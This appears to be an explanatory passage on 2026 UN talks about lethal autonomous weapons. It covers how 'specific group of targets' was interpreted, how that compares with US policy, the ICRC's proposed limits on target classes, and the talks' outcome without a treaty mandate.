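It matters whether "specific" describes the group or each target in it. Suppose an officer sees a column of about ten vehicles from far away and orders an attack on it. The officer has identified a specific group. But if one of the vehicles is a bus that the officer took for an army truck, it is hard to call the column a group of specific targets, because nobody has looked at each vehicle.

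Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan had a different objection, that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole because it did not account for this. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and New Zealand thought the addition could be useful.

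Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair stated for the record how to interpret "specific group of targets". According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the phrase means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they identified. It doesn't cover a category or class within which the weapon selects its own targets. This interpretation is very close to the US definition of a specific target group, which also gives a formation as an example. It doesn't require anyone to have examined each member of the group, and the chair mentioned no limit on how old the identification may be.

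The UN definition differs from the US directive in two ways. It counts a planner's choice as well as an operator's, so a target that someone picked weeks earlier at headquarters could qualify. The chair also said that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function, whereas the US category depends on intended use. It is unclear how this capability test fits with the UN's exclusion. A Hornet that can hunt for trucks still has that capability when its operator marks one particular truck, and the chair didn't explain whether the exclusion would then cover the drone or only that attack.

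### Limits on what a person may leave open

The exclusion determines which weapons future rules would cover, but it doesn't require anyone to choose a particular target. For weapons that meet the definition, the December 2025 draft recommended limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own, but it gave no figures. A commander could comply by writing down "tanks, two hours, this valley, five attacks," and the draft had no test for whether two hours was too long.

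In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called for firmer limits on which classes a person may specify, urging governments to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts had contained such a restriction. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. The bus may be a military objective when someone describes it to the weapon but a civilian object when the weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to change status in this way.

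The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders may no longer be attacked, and a general target description written before launch does not reliably exclude such soldiers. Under these proposals, people could still order an attack on a class of targets, but only if the class was military equipment.

Türkiye stated nearly the opposite view in September. It said the text didn't rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorized beforehand, and that references to human control created no new legal standard.

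The experts finished in the early hours of September 5, 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down," but said a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

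Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's review conference in November start those negotiations. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to opposition from the US and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so any member can also block a rule on how specific a person's choice of target must be.
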